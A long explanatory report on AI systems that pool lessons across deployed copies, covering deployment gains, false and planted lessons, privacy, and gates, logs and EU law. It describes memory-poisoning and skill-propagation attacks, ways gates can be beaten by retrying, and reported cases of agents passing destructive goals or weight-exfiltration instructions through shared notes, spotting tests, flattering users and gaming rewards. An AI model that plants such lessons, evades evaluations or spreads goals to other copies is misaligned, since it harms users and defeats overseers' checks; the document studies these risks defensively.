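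Pooled learning should in some ways be easier to notice than faster research, because it takes place in customers' offices as well as inside a laboratory. An engineer at the shipping company may well notice if its copy already knows about a fault that no one there has ever seen. Reed thinks policymakers worry too much about what AI companies do with models internally, since the next big gains will require wide deployment. But a customer who notices an improvement usually can't tell whether the developer trained on other customers' sessions or found a better way to train.

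Google DeepMind's statements in late 2026 show how hard it is to tell from outside. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that its AI research had not significantly accelerated end-to-end, and that people remained involved even though AI was automating some parts of the work. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It also reports that the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and more organizational investment.

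Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times in an interview published on November 29 that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). The company had released four of the models between October 13 and November 18, starting with Argon. Kavukcuoglu didn't claim that recursive self-improvement could run without people.

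Both statements could be true. AI might save researchers weeks of debugging and tuning without changing the overall rate of progress, if that rate depends mostly on computing power. The later models may also have benefited more than Argon did. Or Kavukcuoglu may use "recursive self-improvement" for any help AI gives its developers, while the October report looked for a measurable change in the whole research process. But the shift from "no significant acceleration" to "a major factor" in under two months is hard to explain unless something really changed or the words were used differently.

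Neither account separates out what Google's models learned from their users, so outsiders can't tell how much of Gemini 4's improvement, if any, came from deployment.

### Four proposed signs

Four measurements would help separate gains due to deployment from those due to AI-accelerated research. They are a proposal, not an established test.

The pooling delay is the easiest to measure. A tester could invent a software library with an odd fault, let one copy discover the fault while working, and record how long it takes for half of the other copies to avoid it without having encountered it themselves. Because the library is invented, a model couldn't have learned about the fault in advance through better research.

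A short delay shows that lessons spread between copies, but the lessons might not help much. The second sign is therefore how much better a copy performs than one that is cut off from the pool. Both should start from the same checkpoint, use the same amount of computing power and keep their own notes, so that the difference comes only from what other copies learned. With shared memory, a developer can make this comparison by switching off one copy's access. With retraining, the comparison is much more expensive because the developer has to train a second checkpoint without the other customers' sessions.

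Breadth of transfer is how far from its source a lesson still helps. If the shipping company's sessions improve only the copies at other shipping companies, the pool is like a useful industry handbook. Patel's scenario also requires lessons from shipping to help in insurance or hospital scheduling, at customers that contributed nothing to the pool.

Finally, a developer could test whether deploying more copies keeps helping. It could build separate pools from the work of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 copies and test the same model with each. If the model does hardly better with the largest pool than with the smallest, the copies are probably too similar for more of them to add much. The added copies should work for new customers, since a hundred more copies doing the same job at the same firm would add little even to a very good pool.

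| Sign | If deployment drives the gains | If AI-accelerated research drives them |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling delay | An invented lesson reaches other copies quickly | The lesson may never spread, even as new models improve |
| Gain over a copy cut off from the pool | Large, and growing as the pool grows | Small, because both copies have the same better model |
| Breadth of transfer | Strongest near jobs that copies have already done | Improvement also appears in jobs that no copy has done |
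| Value of an added copy | Adding customers improves results for existing ones | Adding customers changes little, but adding copies to research may help |

Breadth alone is the least decisive of these, because a lesson that spreads to very different jobs would look much like a generally better model. It is more useful when combined with the comparison to a copy cut off from the pool.

Google DeepMind could apply the same idea to Gemini by training small models in four ways. Suppose, again with invented scores, that a model built with last year's methods and user data scores 60. Updating only the methods raises the score to 67, updating only the data raises it to 62, and updating both raises it to 70. Of the 10-point gain, research then accounts for 7 points and deployment for 2. The remaining point comes from combining them, perhaps because the new methods extract more from the same sessions.

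This would show whether users made a large or negligible contribution alongside Kavukcuoglu's "major factor", but not whether people or AI had come up with the new methods. To show that, the company would need records of who proposed each change and how long the work took, or a trial in which some research teams worked without AI.

None of the four signs includes a human organization, so they can show that pooling works but not that it beats people. Testing that would require an AI collective and a human team to do the same job on the same budget, with the human team also allowed to use AI. Waymo is unusually well placed to run the first half of such a test. It could train one version of its driver on a tenth of the fleet's miles and another on all of them, then compare how both perform in simulation with its record on the road. If the version trained on fewer miles drove almost as safely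 as the other, most of that 82% would have little to do with how many cars were learning.

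## What happens when a wrong or hostile lesson reaches every copy?

Suppose the shipping company's copy had blamed the software library for the dropped connection, when the company's own firewall was cutting off idle connections. Testing the connection before each write would still have fixed the program, so the session would have counted as a success, and the pool would have stored a false note about the library. Suppose also that a month later, a bank's copy investigates a program that fails on some nights because a disk is full. The copy finds the note, adds the same test and stops looking, so the program keeps failing.

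A false lesson passes through extraction, storage and retrieval just as a true one does, unless the system tests it on the way.

The bank's session can also make the error look better supported. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes propagation, in which an existing error affects what an agent does, from reproduction, in which that influence ends up in a new lesson. If the bank's session produces a new lesson that the library causes trouble at banks too, the pool seems to contain two independent reports of a fault that doesn't exist. The paper does not present this buildup of errors as inevitable.

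### Honest mistakes

Agents can learn a wrong lesson from a correct answer. *Hippo* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had to list the projects on a software site that its user had contributed to and that had more than 100 stars. The model that wrote the lessons had access to the correct answer, "N/A", and its lesson told future agents to answer "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. Agents retrieved this lesson for three related tasks, answered "N/A" each time, and failed all eight attempts at each task, because those users did have such projects. After a redesign, the lesson explained how to sort the projects and check the stars, and every attempt succeeded. The redesign both hid the correct answers from the model writing the lessons and filtered out lucky successes, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped.

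An agent can perform worse with notes than without them. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), some agents with 30 hours of experience performed worse than agents with none. One had written that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. When the experimenters deleted this belief, the agent built taller towers.

A model can follow a wrong lesson even when it recognizes the correct answer. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory had linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling. Given a math problem with the answer 61, it replied 122, even though it recognized that 61 was correct.

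Some lessons are right for the user who taught them but wrong for others. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital employee who asks an agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past twelve months. The agent saves this definition. When a colleague who means the calendar year asks the same question, the agent applies the saved definition without saying so and gives the wrong number.

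Yang and colleagues wrote 34 such rules, each harmless in its original setting, and tested them on tasks that a GPT-4o agent completed correctly without them. They then added a cleaning step, in which a model removed personal conventions from each record before saving it. The table shows how often a rule from one user changed the result for another.

| Shared record | Without cleaning | With cleaning |
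|---|---|---|
| Past queries to one hospital database (MIMIC-III) | 60% | 41% |
| Past queries to another (eICU) | 71% | 33% |
| Conversations in a simulated Slack workspace | 57% | 6% |

Cleaning worked well on conversations because it removed the only trace of the rule, but the hospital records also contained program code that implemented the rule, which later agents copied. Almost all failures on eICU (98% without cleaning) were confident wrong answers, which a user would have no obvious reason to question. But Yang and colleagues designed their rules to cause errors and paired them with closely related tasks. The figures show how easily a local habit can pass to another user, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary offices.

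A pool could try to admit only well-supported claims, but repetition is easy to mistake for support. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, used made-up facts to study teams of six agents with a shared store. Another agent then answered questions using only the store. If the store held a false belief and nothing contradicted it, that agent repeated it 97 to 99% of the time. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the agent had no other source. The next table shows what several admission rules let through when all the agents ran Claude Opus 5.

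| Rule for admitting a claim | False claims admitted | True claims admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% |
| The claim's cited sources support it and none contradicts it | 67% | 53% |
| A model judges that it should be admitted | 47% | 44% |
| Two independent sources support it | 25% | 11% |
| A recent source labeled authoritative supports it, with no contradiction | 12% | 35% |

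Requiring two independent sources kept out a larger share of the true claims than of the false ones. Many useful discoveries start with a single sighting, as the dropped connection did. The rule that relied on authoritative sources did best, but a false claim with the right label can get past it. Li and colleagues also tested a commercial memory system that merges duplicates. It removed repetition but hardly reduced how often agents adopted false beliefs.

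Wrong lessons can do the most damage when they are closely relevant to the task. Hu and colleagues found in a web test that flawed attempts hurt agents that shared experience much more than agents that didn't. They warn against concluding that private memory is more robust, because the private lessons came from other websites, while the shared ones were usually about the site the agent was working on.

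### Planted lessons

An attacker can also plant a lesson, which researchers call memory poisoning. This usually doesn't require access to the memory itself. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, lets the attacker alter what a tool returns during a session, but not the user's requests, later tool results or the memory software. The altered text enters the session record, and the system may save it as something the agent learned.

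*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier attack in which text from a single tool call had no effect until a later session triggered it. The attack succeeded 85 to 100% of the time against leading models. Other attacks look less practical. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that one needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which a memory system that removes duplicates would prevent.

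Defenses built for single conversations don't work as well against hostile text stored in memory. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) found that agents that usually resisted an attack within one interaction were still vulnerable when the hostile text stayed in storage and took effect later. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that existing defenses against hostile instructions fail to cover memory poisoning, and that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit. This is a problem for pooled learning, which depends on frequent writing and retrieval. A planted lesson doesn't have to be based on false information. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites an attack that uses experiences that are correct in their own setting but lead the agent to write an overly general rule.

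A bad lesson can also spread through skills, because agents use old skills to write new ones. *EVOMAL* (2026) studies coding agents that copy part of a planted skill into skills of their own, which the system then stores and retrieves like any others. It models this as a branching process, as epidemiologists do with infections. If each bad skill leads to an average of R new ones, the nth generation contains about Rⁿ. For example, if agents retrieve each bad skill 20 times and copy the bad part 10% of the time, R is 2 and the tenth generation has about a thousand bad skills. If they retrieve each one only five times, R is 0.5 and the bad part dies out. In the paper's tests, the planted material persisted in agents running Gemma 4 but died out with another model. The outcome depended on how readily the agents copied it and whether the copies kept matching later tasks.

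The number of bad entries an attacker needs depends on whether the copies learn through written memory or retraining. In a written memory of a million entries, one bad entry can be enough if it is the closest match for a task. Retraining dilutes each example among all the others, but *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a few hundred examples still measurably changed the model's behavior for everyone, even when mixed with honest feedback. The simulated attackers could only send prompts and rate the answers, as any user can, and the change also appeared in situations unlike the ones they had rated. A few hundred ratings is very little for a product with millions of users, though a real developer may filter feedback or give it less weight than the experiment did.

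Averaging weights would dilute a hostile customer's changes along with useful ones, unless the hostile changes were unusually large. A merging method that preserves rare lessons would also preserve rare hostile ones. Patel, on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, asks how a developer could stop users from planting "some kind of malicious inclination" in a model that pools what it learns, but offers no answer.

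### Private information

A true, useful and well-meant lesson can still contain information that its owner never agreed to share. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study with simulated users in which a pooled memory returned one user's entries to another. Keeping separate stores, filtering entries by owner, or checking who owned the retrieved text before the agent used it could stop this.

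All three keep one user's entries away from other users, so they suit preferences and personal history. They don't help with a lesson the developer wants to share, which must first be stripped of private details. A system can replace names and prices with placeholders, but the hospital experiment suggests that a cleaning step can miss details inside code, and a copied program could easily contain a server's address or a password.

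Even a carefully cleaned lesson can reveal something. According to the survey, a record's presence in the store can matter even if nobody can reconstruct its contents. If the shipping company's rivals could find out that its copy had stored a procedure for closing a port office, they could draw a conclusion without knowing which office it was.

Private information is harder to remove from weights than from notes. An administrator can delete a note, although agents may already have copied it elsewhere. If a model memorized private text during retraining, there is no entry to delete, so the developer has to go back to an earlier checkpoint or retrain without that text.

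### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI said its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

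Changes that are harmless separately can do this together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the old rewards scored a flattering answer 0.3 below a frank one. A new signal from user ratings raises the flattering answer's score by 0.2, and two other changes each raise it by 0.1. Training still favors the frank answer after any one of these changes, but after all three the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher, and training makes it more common.

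OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly worried about tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings used in training, and a model that has learned to win approval will do well on those ratings. Composer's engineers at least had a separate metric to watch when their model started avoiding edits.

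| Date in April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 to Friday 25 | OpenAI releases the update to users |
| Saturday 26 to Sunday 27 | Staff monitor early use and conclude that the behavior isn't acceptable |
| Late Sunday 27 | OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

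This was an ordinary release, unlike Cursor's live training loop, but it is a clear case of many people's feedback changing one model for everybody. Users who wanted frank criticism got the flattering version too. It differs from the other honest mistakes because no single rating was wrong. People did like the answers they approved of, so adding more users would not have averaged the problem away.

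OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said that it would treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release.

### When a narrow lesson changes more than intended

A developer can choose training material partly for its effect on a model's character, but a copy that learns on the job trains on whatever its employer rewards. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to how jobs change people. Lawyers who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time, and salespeople may get better at manipulating others. A model might pick up similar habits from similar jobs, and pooling would then pass them to copies doing other work.

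Two 2025 papers cited by Das and colleagues provide experimental evidence that training can spill over like this. *Emergent Misalignment*, by Betley and colleagues, found that training on a narrow task can make a model misbehave broadly. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, links broad misbehavior to a model learning to game its rewards. If that link holds, a trick like Composer's could affect the model's behavior on other tasks, although Cursor has reported no such effect.

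A 2026 *Nature* paper by Cloud and colleagues found that language models can also transmit behavioral traits through hidden signals in the data they produce. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues mention later work in which one agent shifted the dispositions of others it talked to without any of them noticing.

A developer who trains a model on copies' sessions might therefore remove every openly objectionable sentence and still pass on a trait. These studies don't show how much training on ordinary office work would change a model, or whether the effects of different jobs would cancel out or add up. But given their results, developers can't safely assume that training on shipping records changes only what a model knows about shipping.

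### Could values spread from copy to copy?

Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that some values could spread through shared memory even if they started out very rare. Most values, such as a preference for tidy code, give a copy no reason to affect what other copies want. But a copy that wants long-term influence over the world has a reason to make future copies want the same thing, because they can then help bring it about. Values of this kind would therefore tend to become more common in the pool, and Mallen thinks many of them are dangerous.

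Mallen's example is an AI that occasionally dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does little about this, but sometimes it writes a prominent note urging later copies to care about the issue. The notes accumulate until the copies care enough to act against the developer. Tests before release might find nothing, because the dislike was rare then and testers can't easily reproduce months of accumulated memories.

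The argument applies less well to ordinary retraining. If people decide which behavior to reward, a copy has no direct way to send a message through the weights. It would have to know how the training worked and act in ways that exploit it, perhaps together with other copies.

Copies might also change their values by thinking about them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that an agent with conflicting goals, such as honesty and helpfulness, might rank one above the other or adopt a simpler principle that covers both. Without memory, the agent loses that conclusion when the session ends, but shared memory could pass it to other copies that haven't thought the question through. Several other researchers don't expect agents to reflect on their goals this much, according to the article.

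These are all predictions. Mallen calls the risk speculative and says there were no clear examples of it. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* expects selection through text memories to be weaker and more benign than selection through training. The commenter argues that if training hasn't produced a power-seeking model, everyday use is very unlikely to, but adds that this argument is weaker if the developer worked hard to prevent power-seeking values during training and did nothing about them afterwards.

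Researchers have observed that a copy can pass on a bad goal that somebody gave it. Das and colleagues tested 11 models in 20 situations. In one situation, an agent's instructions led it to treat a folder of team documents as a threat. It lacked permission to delete the folder, so it left a note in memory. A second agent, which had ordinary instructions, an unrelated task and permission to delete files, read the note and destroyed the team's only copy of the documents.

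When the first agent's instructions stated the bad goal outright, the second agent carried it out in 58% of runs. When the instructions described only what the first agent cared about, such as a belief that its users depended on its continued operation, the second agent did so in 18% of runs. The ordinary versions of the same models never did this, and Das and colleagues had used an automated search to find the most effective instructions. The experiment therefore shows that memory can pass a goal to a copy that wouldn't otherwise have adopted it, but not that deployed models have such goals.

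Neither of the defenses tested was enough. In one set of runs, having a model check each note before saving it reduced the success rate from 71% to 34%. Switching off the memory feature reduced it to 11% rather than zero, because agents left their notes in ordinary files instead. Goals also passed from weaker models to stronger ones, so replacing a model with a better one doesn't make the old model's notes safe to inherit.

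Openly persuading other agents seems to work less well. Papadopoulos and colleagues placed one agent with a cause to promote among five others working on a coding project. Concern for whales spread easily, and in one run the agents recorded a new "cetacean acoustic preservation project" in their memory. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and two other models, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited.

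Das and colleagues cite reports of a related incident outside such experiments. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests reportedly turned an internal store of software packages into a message board, where later agents read and built on earlier ones' notes. This shows that agents may create their own shared memory when it helps with a task, but it isn't evidence that a lasting value spread among them.

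### Corrections spread too

The same pool that distributes a mistake can distribute the correction, which in a human firm often gets stuck in one office.

How much harm a wrong lesson does depends on how many copies or people use it, and for how long. Suppose it reaches all of a thousand copies and the developer corrects it after two days. That makes 2,000 copy-days of exposure. In a human firm, the same mistake might reach only 50 of a thousand people but last for three months, which makes about 4,500 person-days. On these invented figures the copies come out ahead as long as somebody corrects the mistake within four and a half days. (A copy that does several people's work in a day would have less time.)

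OpenAI took roughly that long with GPT-4o. Because many people were using the model, its behavior mattered a great deal, but the problem also showed up quickly. Users are much less likely to notice a silent wrong answer like those Yang and colleagues found in the hospital databases, so such a mistake could easily outlast the human firm's.

Copies can also correct each other. The agents in *Is this machine playing?* mostly held different false beliefs, and some held none, so the paper suggests that comparing what they had learned would help. An agent that had learned to place blocks reliably could correct the one that threw them. Comparing wouldn't help if they had all made the same mistake.

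Written memory makes some corrections easier because people and models can read it. Das and colleagues ran up to 100 unrelated sessions after an agent had left a bad note, to see whether the note's influence would fade. In five of the eight cases where the memory grew substantially, the note stayed about as effective as before. One of the other three notes was an instruction to copy the model's weights to an outside machine. The agent in the eleventh session recognized this as hostile and added a warning to the memory, and no later agent followed the instruction. The three notes that lost their influence were the three most harmful in the test, while notes that looked like ordinary office policy mostly kept theirs.

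*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* likewise found that models recovered from planted claims that contradicted what they already knew. Prior knowledge probably helps a model recover from a false claim about a famous city, but no model would know from its training whether the shipping company's firewall drops idle connections.

Deleting the original mistake may not be enough, because other lessons can depend on it. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) found that removing a faulty skill did not fully restore performance once agents had built other skills from it. In the shipping company's case, someone would have to find the false note about the library, the bank's note that seemed to confirm it, and any skill that has copies add the test and stop looking.

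## Should deployers gate pooled updates, log them, or both?

To undo the false note about the database library, someone has to find out which copy wrote it, which copies read it and what they did with it. A log records those facts. It can shorten the time a bad lesson stays in use, but it doesn't stop the lesson from spreading. A gate requires an update to pass a test or get approval before it reaches other copies, which reduces the number of bad lessons that spread.

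### Why tests before release lose their force

Developers test a model before release, and the results stay useful because the weights don't change afterwards. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), Fazl Barez imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot that passes its tests and then keeps learning from its users. Some are security researchers who discuss software weaknesses for good reasons, and CodeBot gets better at exploiting those weaknesses. Others object when it refuses a request, and because many of them have a legitimate purpose, it learns to refuse less often. It may also learn to recognize tests and behave more cautiously during them. After six months, the original test results no longer describe the model, even though nobody attacked it.

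CodeBot is invented, but ordinary training has had similar effects. Chan's talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* cites a finding that training on harmless, widely used data can weaken a model's safety training. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, mentions a model that was more inclined to talk about goblins after its developer rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational style, a side effect few developers would have thought to test for.

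Pacchiardi and colleagues say a developer would ideally test the system again after every update, but they consider this infeasible for general-purpose systems that change often and differently for each user. Pooled retraining removes the differences between users, though updates may still be frequent. If every copy gets the same update, the developer has one model to test, rather than the million that would result from learning separately for a million users.

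The updates are still very frequent. At one checkpoint every five hours, which is Cursor's pace, the number released between one quarterly inspection and the next is

91.25 days × 24 hours ÷ 5 hours = 438

A quick automatic test fits into a five-hour cycle, and Cursor runs one. But the tests that matter most for dangerous abilities are slow. To find out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, experts give it increasingly sophisticated requests and then write a report. They can't repeat that process for every update when a five-hour cycle produces 438 of them a quarter.

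Chan adds that a model may adapt to tests that a developer keeps repeating, especially if the results feed back into its training. Pausing learning during each test would keep the questions out of the training data, but engineers could still repeatedly choose the checkpoints that score best on the same questions, which has much the same effect.

Some checks that take less effort may keep working as the model changes. Chan suggests classifiers that monitor a model during use, and metamorphic tests, which check that an answer stays the same when something irrelevant changes. A driverless car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, and a tester can check this even after the laws have changed. The shipping company could check that its copy gives the same advice about a database whichever customer's name appears in the request. Chan notes that these methods probably aren't enough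 and that researchers haven't yet applied them to continual learning.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose forecasting instead. A developer would put the system through long stretches of simulated work, pause its learning at intervals to test it, and use the results to train a monitor that predicts how new experience will change the system. This may fail because, as with long-range weather forecasts, tiny initial differences can grow until prediction is hopeless. A system might also settle into a bad pattern that none of the simulations reached. Developers can't rule out such a pattern, however many simulations go well, though a single bad run would reveal one. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't know how serious these obstacles are, and want developers to find out by experimenting on today's systems.

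### What an automatic test lets through

Suppose that 10 of every 100 candidate updates are harmful and that an automatic test wrongly passes 10% of the harmful ones. One harmful update in every hundred candidates still reaches every copy. If the test also rejects 10% of the 90 good updates, 81 of them get through, so one accepted update in 82 is harmful. In general, the harmful share of accepted updates is

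hm / (hm + (1 − h)g)

where h is the share of candidates that are harmful, m is the share of harmful ones that the test misses, and g is the share of good ones that it passes. With 438 candidates a quarter, about four harmful updates would get past this gate between inspections.

A second test with the same error rate would reduce the leak to one in a thousand candidates, but only if the two tests made unrelated mistakes, and two AI judges often make the same mistakes. An attacker can also keep trying. If each hostile lesson has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is over half after seven attempts and about 90% after 22. A developer should log rejected lessons as well as accepted ones, so that it can block a source that keeps failing.

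SkillClaw, which revises skills overnight, has a gate of this kind. Ma and colleagues argue that because the gate accepts only improvements, "the deployed skill pool does not degrade over time." That would be nearly true if the test were perfect, but twice in the simulation, unchanged skills scored higher on a retest, by 4.6 and 8 points, and the gate recorded both results as "Accept".

Random variation of that size can let a harmful skill through. Suppose a new skill lowers the true success rate by 2 points, and the measured difference between the old and new skills varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. The new skill will then look better than the old one about 34% of the time. Averaging 16 runs of the test cuts the standard deviation to 1.25 points and the chance of this error to about 5%, but requires 16 times as much testing.

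Even a perfectly accurate test can miss problems it doesn't measure. SkillClaw tests a skill on relevant tasks from the day's work, so a planted skill that worked normally until some later trigger would pass. A pool can also get worse without any update. If the library's makers change the idle limit, a true note about it in the pool becomes false. A gate that checks only new updates can't catch that, so the developer also has to retest old lessons.

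### Slower and stricter gates

In a staged release, a few copies get the update before the rest. Suppose 1,000 copies use it for a day and do 20 tasks each. The chance of seeing at least one failure is about 86% if the update causes a visible failure in one task in 10,000, but only 2% if it causes one in a million. Somebody also has to recognize the failure. For example, OpenAI tried its flattering version of GPT-4o on a small group of users first, and they seemed to like it. With a five-hour update cycle, a one-day trial would also mean testing about five checkpoints at once, each built on others that hadn't yet passed.

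Human approval works for written lessons, up to a point. If copies propose 500 lessons a day and each takes two minutes to read, reviewing one day's lessons takes almost 17 hours. Reviewers would probably spot a password or an instruction to email the payroll somewhere, but they would probably miss the false note about the library, which is plausible, unless they checked the firewall. Reviewers can't read new weights, so they can only approve the test results.

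A drift limit works differently. The developer tests one checkpoint thoroughly and then measures how far each later one has moved from it. Barez suggests limits of this kind, with a new evaluation whenever a model goes too far. One possible measure is

D = average over test requests of Σ p_new(a) · log(p_new(a) / p_old(a))

where p(a) is the probability that a model gives answer a, and the sum covers all possible answers. D is zero if the old and new models behave identically on those requests.

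A drift limit has to compare each checkpoint with a fixed one, not just the previous one. If each checkpoint scores 0.1 points lower on a safety test than the one before, no practical test will detect a single step, but after 438 steps the score will be almost 44 points lower. A drift limit is much worse at catching narrow changes, since a planted instruction that affects one request in a million hardly moves an average. It also measures how much a model has changed, not whether the change is good, so a model that has learned a lot of useful accounting will reach the limit too.

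Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest two related controls. Gated adaptation stops a system from accumulating more experience than its monitors can reliably forecast, and a circuit breaker pauses or reverses learning when the forecasts start to fail. Barez hopes researchers will eventually look inside the model instead. If they knew which 50 internal features made it refuse harmful requests, they could check those 50 after every batch of updates. No one has mature methods for tracking such features while a model learns.

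The strictest gate is a ban on sharing between customers. It would stop both the shipping company's mistakes and its fixes from reaching the bank. A bad lesson could still spread among the shipping company's own copies. And if customers' models kept learning through weight updates, the developer would again have a separate, changing model to test for each customer, a problem that pooling had reduced.

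| Gate | What it catches best | What gets past it | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic test | Lost abilities and known kinds of harm | Rare, unfamiliar or deliberately hidden faults | Minutes to hours |
| Staged release | Frequent, visible failures in real work | Rare faults, slow harm and anything users enjoy | A day or more |
| Human approval | Written lessons that are plainly private or hostile | Plausible falsehoods, and most changes to weights | Hours to days |
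| Drift limit | Many small changes that add up | Narrow changes | None until the model reaches the limit |
| No sharing between customers | All spread from one customer to another | Bad lessons within one customer | The lesson never arrives |

### What a useful log contains

A log entry should let somebody who wasn't there work out what happened and undo it. For the false note about the library, with invented details, it might look like this:

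| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | One session at customer 212; the program worked after one change; the copy had read no earlier note on the subject |
| Change | Added a note that the library drops connections after ten idle minutes |
| Approver | Automatic test, version 9; no person |
| Recipients | 340 copies at 31 customers loaded the note; 12 of them later wrote notes or skills that mention the library |
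| Test results | The repaired program ran for seven nights; nobody tested the library separately |
| Route to reversal | Delete the note, recheck the 12 later entries, warn the 31 customers |

A record of what a copy had already read is easy to leave out of a log, but it is very useful. For example, the bank's log entry would show that its copy had read the shipping company's note before it also blamed the library, so the two reports weren't independent.

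The list of recipients lets an administrator who deletes the original note complete the correction by quickly finding the 12 entries that may depend on it. The test results show what nobody checked, so an engineer who later suspects the firewall can see at once that the evidence against the library was weak.

All of this is fairly easy with text. Software can record the exact words before and after each edit, and a shared memory system can record which copies load each note. Barez writes that removing a harmful document means fixing a reference, while removing a harmful pattern from a model's weights is more like brain surgery, and that nobody knows how to do the second reliably.

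For new weights, a developer can still log which sessions went into each batch, how it scored them, who approved the checkpoint and which copies loaded it. But the log would record the change itself as a very long list of numbers that nobody can interpret. To find out what one customer's sessions had taught the model, the developer would have to train it twice, with and without them, and compare the results.

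Reversal is also cruder, because restoring an old checkpoint removes every later lesson. If a harmful update arrives at a random time between quarterly inspections and nothing else reveals it, it will go unnoticed for about 46 days on average. Going back that far would discard about 219 checkpoints of learning. A large company could easily afford to store a whole quarter's checkpoints, which would fill 438 terabytes at a terabyte each.

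The developer could recover most of the lost learning by retraining the old checkpoint on all the later sessions except the bad ones. To do that, it must have kept the sessions, which contain customers' code, messages and perhaps patients' records. If a customer asks the developer to delete its data, the developer can't use that data for retraining.

Developers can partly resolve this conflict by identifying customers in the log by codes, storing the key separately, and leaving full sessions on the customers' own machines. After a deletion, the developer can keep the date, the code and the list of affected checkpoints, which is enough to trace where a lesson went but not to check whether it was right. A complete log of what every customer's copies had learned would also be a tempting target for thieves. In a legal analysis, *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) warns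 that continuous monitoring of individual users' models could raise privacy concerns.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has provisions for high-risk systems that keep learning. High-risk systems include safety components of many regulated products and tools for hiring or judging creditworthiness. The shipping company's coding agent probably isn't high-risk, but the same model probably would be if the company used it to rank job applicants.

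Under Article 43, the provider of a high-risk system has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, paragraph 4 says that changes the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The provider of a hiring tool could therefore describe in advance what the tool may learn and how its performance may change, and then release updates within those bounds without a new assessment each time.

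Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk that a learning system's biased outputs become its future inputs, and to guard against attackers who tamper with training data. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks or substantial modifications. Providers normally have to keep these logs for at least six months. The logs don't necessarily show what a system learned, though. For example, a provider could record each time its hiring tool ran without recording which customer's feedback had changed it.

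*Recital 155* in the Act's preamble, on the European Commission's site, also calls monitoring after sale "key" to dealing promptly with risks from systems that continue to "learn" in use.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act on July 27, leaves Articles 12 and 15 unchanged. It replaces paragraph 3 of Article 43, on products that other EU safety laws already cover, but does not replace the article's rule on planned changes. However, it lets the Commission limit some requirements for such products, including record-keeping, if the other laws protect people at least as well.

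The amendment mainly delays the rules on learning systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply to high-risk uses such as hiring from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late, and only one, on quality management, had come out by October 2026. As of December 2026, then, no provider has to follow the rules on learning systems. When the rules do apply, they will treat a system that learns from one hospital the same way as one that shares lessons among a thousand.

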